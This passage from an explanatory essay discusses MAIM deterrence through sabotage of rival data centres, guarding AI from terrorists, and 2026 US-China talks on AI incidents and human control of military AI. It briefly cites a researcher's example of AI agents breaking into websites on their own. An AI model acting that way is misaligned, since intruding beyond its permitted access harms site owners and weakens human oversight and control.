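The most serious objection is escalation. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that sabotage would reliably stop an AI project, and warned that attacking another great power's data centres could start a war. Defenders of MAIM answer that states would try hidden sabotage first, and that the main purpose is to push rivals into negotiating. Stuxnet, a computer program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without causing a war. But Iran replaced them, and the United States and Israel eventually bombed its plants. Unlike China and the United States, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

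MAIM also needs the assurance that Schelling thought every threat required. A government that limits its AI research must believe that its rivals will not sabotage its data centres and will limit their own research too. Otherwise it might as well continue the research in secret. On present evidence, the threat of sabotage is probably a real reason for the United States and China to be cautious, but not a dependable way to stop either of them.

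*Superintelligence Strategy* treats terrorists separately from states because they have no data centres to threaten. It proposes keeping dangerous AI from them much as governments guard uranium, by tracking advanced chips, protecting the files that contain a trained model, and building safeguards into the models people can use. The United States and China both have an interest in this, even while competing. The comparison with uranium works fairly well for chips, since few factories make the best ones, but not for trained models, because nobody can recover a copy once it is public.

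### The American and Chinese talks

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that a new forum between the two countries would meet by November, and that they had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gave the example of OpenAI agents that had broken into websites on their own. If such agents got into Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

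Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first said they had agreed that people should be involved in "any" military decision made by AI, and then that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. The second promise is narrower, since a single drone strike might not count as major. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a more general version, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

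The agreement could still go further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has described a way to check that the other is complying, and the wording would allow a human to approve whatever the software recommends.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. That same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Press reports of the summit do not mention a separate session of the dialogue promised for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. There is still no public definition of an AI incident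 or any indication of who would answer the hotline.
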